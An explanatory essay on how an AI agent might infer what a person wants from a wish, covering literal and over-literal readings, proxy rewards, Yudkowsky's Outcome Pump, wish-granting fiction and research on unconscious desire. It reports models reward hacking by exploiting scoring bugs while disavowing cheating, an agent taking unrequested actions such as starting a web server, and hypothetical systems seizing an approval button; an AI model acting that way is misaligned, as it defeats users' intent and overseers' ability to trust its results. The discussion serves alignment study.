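# Wish-granting AI and unconscious desires: how a machine could infer what a person wants

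## What does it mean to work out what a person wants from a wish?

Value alignment is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to make machines act according to what people want or value. One of its oldest problems concerns wishes. A wish is a request that names an outcome and leaves the means to whoever grants it. The order "Turn off the lamp" specifies the act, whereas many acts could satisfy the wish "Make my evenings calmer," including some that the person who asked would object to.

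People have long asked one another to grant wishes, as when a client tells a builder to make a house warmer, and characters in stories ask gods and genies. People now also ask AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf, such as by sending messages, buying things or running the devices in a house. To grant a wish well, an agent has to work out what result the person wants. This is hard because what people say, what they do and what they would decide after thinking it over often differ. They may also have motives they are unaware of. An agent that could detect such motives might serve its user better than one that only followed her instructions, but it might also do something she never asked for and would hate.

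### One wish, six things to go by

Suppose a woman says "make my evenings calmer" to the agent that manages her home. The agent controls the lights, speakers, screens and calendar, and filters her calls. Its logs show that she reread messages from a former partner on 27 nights out of 30, which she has never mentioned to the agent. The agent could base its actions on any of six things, and her evening would differ depending on which it chose.

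| What the agent goes by | What that is in her case | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the wish | "Make my evenings calmer" | Cuts light, noise and activity as far as it can, and blocks her sister's nightly call along with everything else |
| The intention behind the words | She was thinking of work messages and a loud dishwasher | Holds work messages until morning, runs the dishwasher at noon, lets her sister through |
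| The choices she makes | She opens the old messages almost every night | Has them ready on the bedroom screen at ten |
| A desire she is unaware of | Perhaps she wants the former partner back, and would deny it | Books her a table at the restaurant where the former partner eats on Fridays |
| What she would endorse on reflection | Perhaps, if she saw the count, she would want to stop | Moves the messages to an archive that takes a day to open |
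| What is good for her | Sleep and company, whatever she thinks of either | Turns the screens off at eleven and presses her to see friends |

An agent cannot both show her the messages and lock them away on the same night. It has to choose what to base its decision on, or its makers have to make that choice in advance.

A stated preference is what a person says they want. A revealed preference, a term from economics, is what their choices suggest they want. An unconscious desire is a motive that influences a person's behaviour even though they do not know of it or would deny it. An endorsed desire is one the person would stand by after informed reflection.

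The word "perhaps" appears twice in the table because the logs show only that she opened the messages, not why. She may miss the former partner, but she may also be looking for a date she needs in a dispute over money, or reminding herself why she left. A revealed preference summarises what she does, while an unconscious desire is a theory about why she does it, and several theories fit the same 27 nights.

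Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives a similar list of what an AI system could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel finds problems with nearly all of them. Instructions fail when the machine takes them too literally, and intentions can rest on bad information or aim at harm. Revealed preferences have more serious problems. People choose things that hurt them because they do not know the effects, are addicted, or give the future too little weight. People who have had little in life may also learn to want little, so their choices understate what they would ask for in better circumstances. And behaviour is informative only about situations that actually come up, which leaves out most emergencies. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus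 that revealed preferences are not enough, because a person may click a link without benefiting from it and without the click reflecting their values. The figure of 27 nights has the same limitation, since it also only counts what a person did.

The agent could go by what a person would want if she were rational and well informed, which would remove many errors. But Gabriel points out that the agent could then no longer infer the answer directly from the data, because somebody would have to decide how to correct the data, and that a fully informed person can still want something harmful. Going by her wellbeing avoids that problem, and people agree fairly widely on the core of wellbeing, such as health, security and relationships. However, something can be good for one person without her being entitled to it. Gabriel therefore settles on values, meaning what the agent morally ought to do as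 an individual or a society defines it.

Gabriel's list has no separate entry for unconscious desire. The table has no entry for values because it covers only what one person wants. Other people still limit what the agent may do for her. For example, the former partner may not want to meet her for dinner.

According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), alignment research rarely explicitly addresses the difference between values and preferences, and the popular aim of making AI "helpful, honest, and harmless" conflates usefulness with moral norms.

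### Why an agent needs an account of what its user wants

An agent has to rank the outcomes it could bring about before it acts, whereas a program that only answers questions can leave the choice to the person reading the answers. Engineers often supply this ranking as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the system tries to make as high as possible. When an act could lead to several outcomes, the system multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results.

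Suppose the maker of the house agent scores each evening by its noise, subtracting one point per decibel of average sound. An evening when the woman's sister calls averages 45 decibels and scores −45, while an evening without the call averages 30 and scores −30. The agent therefore blocks the call, even though the woman would prefer the evening with it.

A proxy reward is the reward function someone wrote down, as opposed to the one they had in mind. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that an agent only ever gets a proxy, because human preferences are too complex to write out exactly. They also apply the term to learned rewards. For example, engineers may ask people to choose between pairs of outcomes, fit a neural network to the choices and use its scores as the reward. Those scores still only approximate what people prefer.

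The gap can stay hidden until circumstances change. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. Her reward function works on the dirt paths and lawns she had in mind, but the robot later drives into lava, which she had not planned for.

A system can also affect things that its objective leaves out. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, a system that maximises it will often push the others to extreme values. The noise score has no term for the sister, and her calls drop to zero.

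The amount of harm depends on how capable the agent is. Marklund and colleagues consider a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as well as it did under human management. Even random actions would be unlikely to cause much damage, because it takes skill to write a change that the operators accept. An extremely competent agent that maximises a fixed score is dangerous. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed score leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people prefer. The proof covers only fixed scores, which much research on the problem tries to avoid.

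Value learning, in which an AI system uses evidence to infer what people want instead of having it programmed in, is the main attempt of that kind. Soares compares the task to recognising cats in videos. Writing a rule for this by hand is hopeless, or close to it, but engineers can train a program to do it using examples. Perhaps a program could similarly learn which outcomes people value.

Soares warns that a machine that has worked out what its user intends will not automatically pursue it. People understand that sex evolved for reproduction but still use contraceptives. A machine could likewise model its user's intentions accurately and act on something else, so its makers have to build it to act on what it infers. Soares also asks how a system could learn to act as intended when its operators are poor at identifying their own goals through introspection.

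Often a question is enough to correct this lack of insight. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that if you asked anyone on the street what they want from a self-driving car, they would say "collision avoidance". They would leave out a good deal, such as wanting a car that doesn't make them sick by braking whenever it is unsure. But they would agree that they want to avoid nausea as soon as someone mentioned it. Asking may not help the woman in the example, who might sincerely deny that she wants her former partner back.

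### Two opposite errors

Literal reading means acting on the words of a wish and ignoring what the speaker took for granted, as when the agent blocks the sister's call. Over-reading means acting on a guessed hidden desire as if the person had asked for it, as when the agent books the table at the former partner's restaurant.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says a model should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving a single word is too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed, so a substantive rewrite is too liberal. The document also says the model should attend to the deeper goals behind a request, but not assume too much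 about what a user "really" wants.

Avoiding both errors is hard because correcting one can cause the other. To get past the literal words of a wish, an agent must use other evidence, and the more it uses, the more room it has to invent desires the person doesn't have.

Over-reading is also harder to catch. The woman will notice within days that her sister has stopped calling. But if she denies wanting to see the former partner, the theory that she has an unconscious desire predicts that denial. An agent that treats the denial as evidence for the theory has no way to learn that it was wrong.

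### From King Midas to the agents of 2026

The worry is much older than computers. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, a Roman poem about two thousand years old, the god Bacchus lets King Midas choose a reward, and Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. Bread hardens in his hand and wine turns to gold in his mouth, so he begs Bacchus to undo the wish, and Bacchus does.

Writers on AI tend to treat the Midas story as a failure of specification. Gabriel says Midas got precisely what he asked for but not what he really wanted, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that his wish did not account for his food and his family. Ovid's text also supports a reading in which Midas meant what he said and the intention itself was the mistake. He happily turned twigs, stones and an apple to gold, and hated the gift only once he sat down to eat. Bacchus understood him perfectly well and grieved at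 the harm he saw coming, but still granted the wish, so being understood did not help Midas.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) observed that in many tales magic grants wishes literally, with disastrous results. He expected similar disasters in the real world wherever people and machines work together without a full understanding of the purpose. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games could win on points but leave the nation destroyed. Wiener thought speed made this worse, because when a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, people need to be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

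Wiener did not say which of a person's wants are the real ones. As Gabriel observes, later researchers restated the goal in terms of human values or the user's intentions, which sound similar but are different goals.

Thought experiments followed, including the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that makes a chosen outcome happen. Meanwhile, computer scientists began building systems that learn preferences from behaviour. Russell proposes that a machine should aim only to realise human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. Quanta Magazine, reporting on the proposal, added that such robots would have to deal with people's "subconscious beliefs and unarticulated desires".

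By 2026 AI companies were asking something like this of their products. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published that October, argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to go beyond specific instructions and understand human intentions and values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revised rules explain how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. A month of household logs is one example of such context.

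An agent with those logs will therefore form some picture of what the woman wants, and she may not recognise part of it. This raises the questions of whether a machine can find desires that people do not know they have and arrange their surroundings to serve them, and whether it should. The first question is empirical. The answer depends on whether such desires exist and leave traces a machine can read, and on whether it can tell longing from grief using a month of late-night reading. The second question would remain open even if every guess were right, because the woman asked for calmer evenings and philosophers disagree about which of a person's conflicting wants should count.

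## What do stories of granted wishes show about how they fail?

Most stories about granted wishes end badly, usually in one of two ways. One is literal reading, where the wish comes true exactly as worded, as Midas's did. The other is over-reading, where a machine or a place acts on what people secretly want and grants wishes that nobody made. AI researchers have argued about literal reading for almost twenty years, while over-reading has mostly interested novelists and film-makers.

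### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known modern story of a literal wish. In it, a device called the Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine. The user specifies an outcome, and the device resets time until that outcome occurs. If she specifies heads and flips a coin, she will see heads. The Pump cannot violate the laws of physics, and if the outcome is too unlikely, it breaks down before the outcome occurs.

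The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. Suppose the device resets time after 99% of heads and 1% of tails. A fair coin lands heads half the time, but only 1% of those flips avoid a reset, which leaves 0.5% of all flips. It lands tails the other half, and 99% of those flips avoid a reset, which leaves 49.5%. The odds have gone from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

The Pump is in effect a mindless reward function with a great deal of power behind it. Its user can set different reset probabilities for different outcomes, and so ask for as much of something as possible without knowing how much is available. For a machine that pays out money, Yudkowsky gives a $10 payout a reset probability of 99.999999% and a $100 payout a reset probability of 99.99999%, which makes the larger payout ten times as likely to avoid a reset.

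In the story, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot go in. The Pump doesn't take instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners. So the user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, has the device match it and pick out the rest of her body, and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air, which rapidly increases her distance from the centre, as the user specified.

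Ruling out explosions doesn't help much, because the mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user could add a rule about windows and then others, but each rule only excludes a disaster somebody has already thought of.

The user wanted her to live, and distance was a stand-in for that. But the user also wanted more than her survival. Yudkowsky describes rescues that would be worse than an ordinary one. She could be badly burned, seized and terrified by a giant purple monster, or carried through a wormhole to a desert island, cut off from everyone she knows. The family dog's death would be acceptable if it saved her, but a stranger's would not, and Yudkowsky leaves open whether a convicted murderer's would be.

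A human rescuer doesn't need to be told any of this, because blowing up the building would never occur to them. Yudkowsky thinks this is also why the wish sounds much safer than it is. People don't consider plans they would find abhorrent, so they don't think to forbid them.

Yudkowsky sorts genies into three kinds. Some are too weak or unintelligent to be very dangerous. Others, such as the Outcome Pump, are unsafe whatever the wish. A person can safely say to the third kind, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". Such a genie has to share all the standards by which the person would judge the result, because "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". If it does, the person needn't say anything. A house agent of this kind would have made the woman's evenings calmer before she asked and let her sister's call through.

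### Understanding a wish and acting on it

In *Is "hidden complexity of wishes problem" solved?* (2025), a user of the forum LessWrong observed that language models can explain how to save a grandmother from a burning house without suggesting anything bizarre. The user added that no robot could yet carry out the rescue as safely as a firefighter.

Some people had already concluded from the progress of language models that Yudkowsky was wrong. In May 2024 he added a note to the essay rejecting this. He wrote that he had never expected a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to struggle to understand or predict human values. The example in the essay isn't an AI. His point was that human values are complex, in the sense that a complete description of them would be long, and so a designer has to get a lot into a machine for it to want the right things.

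In a longer reply to critics, Yudkowsky guessed that a few tens of thousands of bits might be enough to describe what people want, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. He used 13,333 bits as a placeholder. That much information has to get into whatever steers the system. He did not claim there that this is hard, and he allowed that it might be as easy as having people type in 13,333 answers.

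There are 2^13,333 ways to answer 13,333 yes-or-no questions, a number with about 4,000 digits, so a system that got its preferences by chance would almost certainly not get ours. The same is true with only 100 questions, which can be answered in 2^100, or about 10^30, ways. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that anything between a hundred and a billion bits is roughly the same problem.

The researcher Matthew Barnett accepts Soares's warning that a machine could understand what people want without pursuing it, but thinks the evidence should still have changed some minds. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he agrees that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) never expected machines to misunderstand people. But he argues that they also expected it to be hard to produce a function that rates how good any outcome is,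 which people could inspect and then build into a machine. A system that merely understands human values doesn't supply such a function, because it might lie about what it knows or stay silent.

Barnett's evidence was OpenAI's model GPT-4. When people asked it which outcomes were good or bad, its answers were nearly as reliable as an average person's, and anyone could read them. He thought a later model of this kind could serve as the function. He quoted a 2017 talk by Soares to show that MIRI had expected this to be hard. In the talk, Soares described a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps going until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail at tasks like filling the cauldron.

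Defenders of MIRI's position reply that a good function is not enough, because it has to take some physical form, such as a person who presses a button to approve an outcome. A capable system could get that approval by drugging the person or taking control of the button. They also argue that experience corrects a system's false beliefs but not its bad preferences. A system with wrong ideas about economics will make predictions that fail, whereas one that is indifferent to people may predict the economy perfectly well. Critics answer that engineers choose what to reward, so they can penalise bad preferences during training just as they penalise mistakes.

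A year later Barnett restated his main claim more simply: language models usually do what the user meant rather than following the wording to a disastrous extreme. He also asked Yudkowsky what observation would count against the theory, and suggested two. One was a model that matches a top-1% human at long computer tasks, carries out instructions as intended and lets people shut it down. The other was an economy in which AI automates scientific research and develops advanced nanotechnology, and everyone is still alive. Otherwise, Barnett noted, the theory's defenders could explain away any evidence by placing the danger at a level of ability that no system had reached. The same complaint appears in the title of "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", a critique by Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists among critiques of the 2025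 book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

Tests of real systems support part of each case. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gave models from several developers problems to solve and scored the results automatically. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), some of the models got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task. These models showed that they knew users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when METR asked. So a system can understand a wish and still act on something else, as Yudkowsky and Soares had said. But these models had a score to raise, so their situation was much like the Outcome Pump's. The result doesn't undermine Barnett's observation about ordinary requests, and he is probably right that a current assistant would not propose blowing up the gas main.

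AI agents that can act in the world can fail in more ways than assistants that only answer. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) distinguishes a "Dionysus" genie, which takes a request literally, from a "golem" genie, which does the right thing but damages everything around it. Dionysus, or Bacchus, is the god who granted Midas's wish. If a user complained about spam calls, a Dionysus genie might change the user's phone number. A golem genie asked to get a concert ticket might pose as millions of buyers and crowd out everyone else.

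Those cases are hypothetical, but Schneier and Raghavan also give a milder, real one. The developer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to find the cause of a stray scroll bar in a web app. It found the bug, but along the way it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and set up a local web server, none of which he had asked for.

Schneier and Raghavan want to measure how far agents depart from what a reasonable person would take a request to mean. By that standard, an agent that books the woman a table at her former partner's restaurant has failed, even if it guessed her secret wish correctly. Barnett's function has a similar limit, because a model that judges outcomes about as well as an average person probably shares many of that person's blind spots, and people are often wrong about what they want.

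### Machines that answer before anyone asks

A machine without such a limit could act directly on the wishes that people don't admit to. In ARTMargins' *The Thing from Inner Space*, the philosopher Slavoj Žižek calls this an "Id-Machine", a mechanism that directly turns our unacknowledged fantasies into reality. The name refers to the id, which in Freud's theory is the part of the mind that contains unconscious drives.

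Žižek traces the idea in cinema to *Forbidden Planet* (1956). A scientist named Morbius lives with his daughter on a planet whose extinct inhabitants, the Krell, built an enormous underground machine that can create anything its users think of. A spaceship arrives, one of its officers kisses the daughter, and an invisible monster begins killing the crew. The machine is creating the monster from Morbius's hostility, without his knowledge. The Krell died out in a single night for the same reason, because they forgot that the machine would also fulfil desires they were unaware of. When the ship's commander works this out, Morbius refuses to believe him.

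Žižek interprets the monster as a father's incestuous rage at men who might take his daughter away. This fits the attacks on the visitors, but the monster had also killed the other members of Morbius's own expedition years before that kiss, so jealousy probably isn't the whole explanation. Even viewers who have seen the hidden desire take physical form can disagree about what it is, so an agent with only a month of household logs may struggle to identify what a person unconsciously wants.

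In *Solaris*, Andrei Tarkovsky's film of a 1961 novel by Stanisław Lem, a planet takes the role of the wish-granting machine. Its surface is an ocean that scientists suspect is a gigantic brain. Kelvin, a psychologist, comes to the station above it and finds his wife Harey beside him in bed, though she killed herself years before, after he left her. He sends her away in a rocket, and the next day she is back. Her memory has gaps because the planet made her from Kelvin's image of her, and he doesn't know everything about the real Harey. She suffers when she realises what she is, so Kelvin's fantasy hurts her too.

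The people on the station didn't ask the planet for any of this, and they never find out why it happens. Žižek considers several possible explanations, including a purely mechanical response, a cruel game and an attempt to help people face what they deny, but Kelvin has no way to tell which is right.

In Žižek's view, the planet reads its visitors correctly, and they suffer because it gives each of them a figure who is central to their inner life but whom they could never accept in reality. If he is right, someone can have a fantasy that matters enormously to them and still need it to remain a fantasy. An agent could then do harm by granting a hidden wish that it had read perfectly.

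Tarkovsky's *Stalker*, as Žižek describes it, is about people who see this danger coming. A guide called Stalker leads a Writer and a Scientist through a guarded territory, the Zone, to a Room that supposedly grants a visitor's deepest wish. At the threshold they are afraid to go in. One of them explains that the Room grants the wish you actually have, which you may not know, rather than the one you think you have. Žižek also attributes their hesitation to a lack of faith, and he quotes Tarkovsky as saying that Stalker invented the Zone to give unhappy people hope. The Room may therefore do nothing, but the visitors are still afraid because they can't be sure what their own wishes are.

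Žižek contrasts Solaris, where wishes come true before people have thought of them, with the Room, where people who could supposedly have anything are unable to form a wish. Unlike Kelvin, the visitors to the Room can stay outside. An agent that books the restaurant table without saying anything puts the woman in Kelvin's position. If it told her that it could look for patterns in her logs and act on them, and then waited, she could decide, as the visitors did, that she would rather not find out.

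Like the planet in Solaris, Yudkowsky's safe genie acts without waiting for instructions. The genie acts on the values by which a person would judge the result, while the planet acts on a fantasy that the person might reject. Someone living with either of them could tell which it was only from the results.

In the short story *Positive Feedback Only*, which its author wrote with Anthropic's Claude and posted on a forum, a machine misreads people and never discovers its mistake. An alien species builds a superintelligence to make reality, where possible, what thinking beings want it to be. The machine infers their preferences from their mental activity, assuming that a being who pictures an event in detail wants it to happen. This assumption holds for its makers, because they rarely picture unwelcome events except as a step towards something better.

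Then the machine encounters humans, who spend much of their time imagining things they dread. A researcher spends an afternoon picturing her grant application being rejected, and the rejection arrives the following Monday. A driver involuntarily imagines swerving into the oncoming lane, and the car behind him swerves. Later the machine brings the hostile gods of a popular wargame to life because so many people are thinking about them.

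The machine works as its makers designed it, but people cannot correct it because it interprets every thought about the problem as another wish. The more clearly someone explains the error, the stronger that wish appears. A researcher who writes a paper warning about the gods strengthens them by picturing them more vividly than most of their worshippers do.

An agent could make the same mistake with the woman's logs. If she rereads the old messages out of grief or dread, an agent that takes rereading as a sign of wanting will give her more of what hurts her. If she then complains to it about her former partner, she adds another mention of him to the logs.

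### Four assumptions

Stories about hidden wishes tend to assume that a person has a desire they are unaware of, that something can read it, that this thing acts on the desire without being asked, and that the person cannot veto the action. *Forbidden Planet* and *Solaris* come closest to making all four assumptions. *Stalker* and *Positive Feedback Only* each change some of them.

| Story | Is there a hidden desire? | Can anything read it? | Does it act unasked? | Can the person stop it? |
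|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forbidden Planet* | Yes, Morbius's hostility | Yes | Yes | Only at the end, when Morbius disowns the monster and dies |
| *Solaris* | Yes, a fantasy Kelvin could not accept | Yes | Yes | No, Harey comes back |
| *Stalker* | The visitors fear so | Nobody finds out | No, a visitor has to go in | Yes, by staying outside |
| *Positive Feedback Only* | Often not, since people picture what they dread | Its makers assumed so, wrongly | Yes | No, objections count as wishes |

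Much of the horror in these stories comes from the lack of a veto, which designers of a real system could choose to include. But adding a veto may not solve the problem. The Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and Yudkowsky gives any future in which the user presses it a reset probability of nearly 1. The device should therefore avoid whatever would upset the user enough to press it. In the story, the user has barely started to reach for the button when a burning beam falls and crushes them. A dead user can't press the button, so it makes this future no more likely to be reset than one in which the user has no regrets.

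A story can refute a general claim because one coherent counterexample is enough, even if it is fictional. The story of Midas challenges the claim that people are always better off with exactly what they asked for, since he got his wish and suffered for it. *Solaris* poses a similar problem for the view that an agent only needs to read hidden desires accurately.

Stories are poor evidence of how often such failures would happen. A writer decides what a character secretly wants and can give the machine that knowledge, but the designer of a real agent has to find a source for it. A wish that turns out well also gives a writer little to build a plot on. And readers can draw incompatible lessons from the same story, as they did with the Outcome Pump. METR had to run actual models to find out whether they cheat on tasks they understand, because nobody could have learned that from the story.

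The makers of the house agent control two of the four assumptions, whether it acts without asking and whether the woman can stop it. They can't control whether she secretly wants her former partner back, or whether such a wish would leave any trace in 27 nights of reading.

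## Do people have unconscious desires that a machine could read?

Psychologists disagree about whether someone could want a former partner back without knowing it, and about what traces such a desire would leave. Some picture an unconscious desire as a wish stored in the mind until someone finds it. Others think several processes compete to control what a person does, and that none of them is what the person "really" wants. Still others think people often decide what they want only when they have to choose.

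### Freud's disguised wishes

The idea of a hidden wish comes mostly from Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. In *The Interpretation of Dreams*, published in late 1899, he argued that dreams fulfil wishes that the dreamer has pushed out of consciousness, often out of guilt or because society forbids them. In the 1920s he traced such wishes to the id, which seeks immediate satisfaction without regard for morality or logic, so contrary impulses can coexist in it.

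Freud thought these wishes appear only in disguise, because a censor in the mind blocks them in their plain form. He compared this to wartime censorship of newspapers, which writers got round by hinting at what they couldn't print. A dream likewise replaces the forbidden thought with a symbol or an allusion. To recover the wish, Freud asked patients to say whatever came to mind about each detail of the dream.

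On this theory, the woman's reading could disguise a wish that has little to do with her former partner. A machine would then need to know the rules of disguise as well as what she did, and if those rules are loose enough, it could interpret any log as evidence of any wish.

The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre objected that Freud's censor has to recognise a wish as forbidden in order to hold it back, so some part of the person must already know about the wish. He thought this was better described as bad faith, a kind of self-deception. A defender of Freud could reply that a filter can block things without understanding them, as when someone's mind turns away from any thought that makes them anxious. But Freud's censor also lets wishes through if they are suitably disguised, which is harder to do without understanding them.

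Most research psychologists have dropped Freud's dream theory as false or untestable. Critics say he generalised from patients with serious mental problems, and nightmares are hard to explain as fulfilled wishes. Some neuroscientists have found that dreaming engages a brain system that also drives motivation in waking life. This fits the idea that dreams involve wanting, but it doesn't show that dreams disguise anything.

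People can also be unaware of their motives without having repressed them. *Self-Knowledge*, a review of why people misjudge themselves, distinguishes repression from a more ordinary cause, people's lack of full access to their own mental processes. Most of the experimental evidence concerns this second cause.

### Wrong about their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. A survey of 378 people looking at four nightgowns also found that they favoured the one on the right.

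In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the word pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

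Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects'. Critics replied that several of the studies used unsuitable statistics and that people do sometimes know what influenced them. The experiments reveal hidden causes of behavior, which need not be desires. Position affected which stockings people chose, but not because they secretly wanted stockings on the right. Similarly, the woman may open the old messages partly because the app is next to her alarm clock on the screen, and an agent that discovered this would learn nothing about what she wants.

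Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people would notice being given the option they had rejected. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% by any measure. Some justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had. Raters found the explanations for switched faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices.

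Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. Members of the same group later switched foods and drinks that people had just tasted or smelled. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people noticed no more than half of the switches.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) argues that many people notice when their choices have been switched but don't say so. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen, and the computer switched eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the switches at the time. After the experimenters explained the trick, participants identified most of the others, which brought the total to 92%. Of the ten people who had reported no switches during the experiment, nine said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had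 given reasons for the pictures anyway. People's pupils also widened at switches they hadn't reported, a sign of surprise.

The objection is weaker for faces, which Johansson and colleagues used. In a second experiment, 23 people reported 60% of the switched faces at the time and 72% in total, so about a quarter may have gone unnoticed. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) also found, in three experiments, that people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Choice blindness is probably real but much rarer than the figure of 13% suggests.

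An agent has reason to be careful whichever side is right. Suppose it changes the woman's evening and she gives a good reason for liking the result. She may have invented the reason because she didn't notice the change, or because she did notice and assumed the agent knew best.

### Wanting without liking

Research on addiction gives better evidence of unconscious desire itself. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews work that separates liking, the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", a pull towards the reward that cues can trigger. In the 1980s most researchers believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. They could test this in rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. After researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas, rats never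 ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips as usual when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food harder without seeming to like it more.

According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated drug use can make this system overreact to drug cues for months or years in vulnerable people. These people may want a drug more and more while liking it the same amount or less.

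Wanting can also escape a person's notice. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an injection. In one session, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too small to feel or to cause any detectable change in the heart and circulation. The users said that both buttons gave a placebo, and they often insisted that they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a tiny dose of morphine that they took to be a placebo, but not for a real placebo.

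These people sincerely denied a motive that guided their choices, and a machine that counted button presses could have detected it. This was an unconscious desire as defined earlier, but a very simple one, for an immediate chemical effect. The experimenters could identify it because they knew what was in each injection, whereas nobody knows what the woman gets from the old messages.

Some researchers explain repeated drug use as habit, which requires no desire. Robinson and Berridge retell a story by the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. Guthrie had just finished an apple, and he was so used to lighting a cigarette after eating that he had done it automatically. Robinson and Berridge accept that habits play a part, but they point out that people with addictions keep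 finding new ways to get money and locate sellers, which a fixed routine would not explain. The same reasoning could help interpret the woman's logs. If the messages ended up in another folder and she went looking for them night after night, habit would be a poor explanation.

The closest study to her case is about social media. Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, asked 411 people aged 18 to 30 how much they enjoyed social media and how strongly they felt urges to use it. Enjoyment explained 6% of the variation in how often people checked, and urges explained a further 12.9%. Enjoyment explained 5.3% of the variation in time spent, and urges a further 2.1%. If the same holds for old messages, how many nights she opens them would be a better guide to her urges, and how many minutes she spends on them would be a somewhat better guide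 to her enjoyment. Both would be weak guides, because enjoyment and urges left most of the variation unexplained.

Wadsley and Ihssen also looked for motivation that people might not be aware of. Participants pressed keys to move towards or away from logos on a screen. They approached social media logos in 666 milliseconds on average, compared with 784 for other apps. But differences in this tendency explained less than 2% of the variation in checking, and people's own reports of their urges predicted it far better. So an agent might do well to ask the woman whether she feels a pull to open the messages before it searches for hidden signs.

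### Tests that try to get behind self-report

The implicit association test is the best-known attempt to measure attitudes without asking about them. People sort words or pictures using two keys, and the test compares their speed when different categories share a key. Someone who sorts faster when "cake" shares a key with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones gets a score in favour of cake.

Two decades into research on such tests, Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* that they predict behaviour weakly and add almost nothing to predictions based on what people say about themselves. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* compared how well the test and three alternatives predicted 250 outcomes related to bias. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the test's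 average correlation with the outcomes was .079, which corresponds to about 0.6% of the variation in them (the correlation squared). The alternatives' average correlations ranged from .028 to .098.

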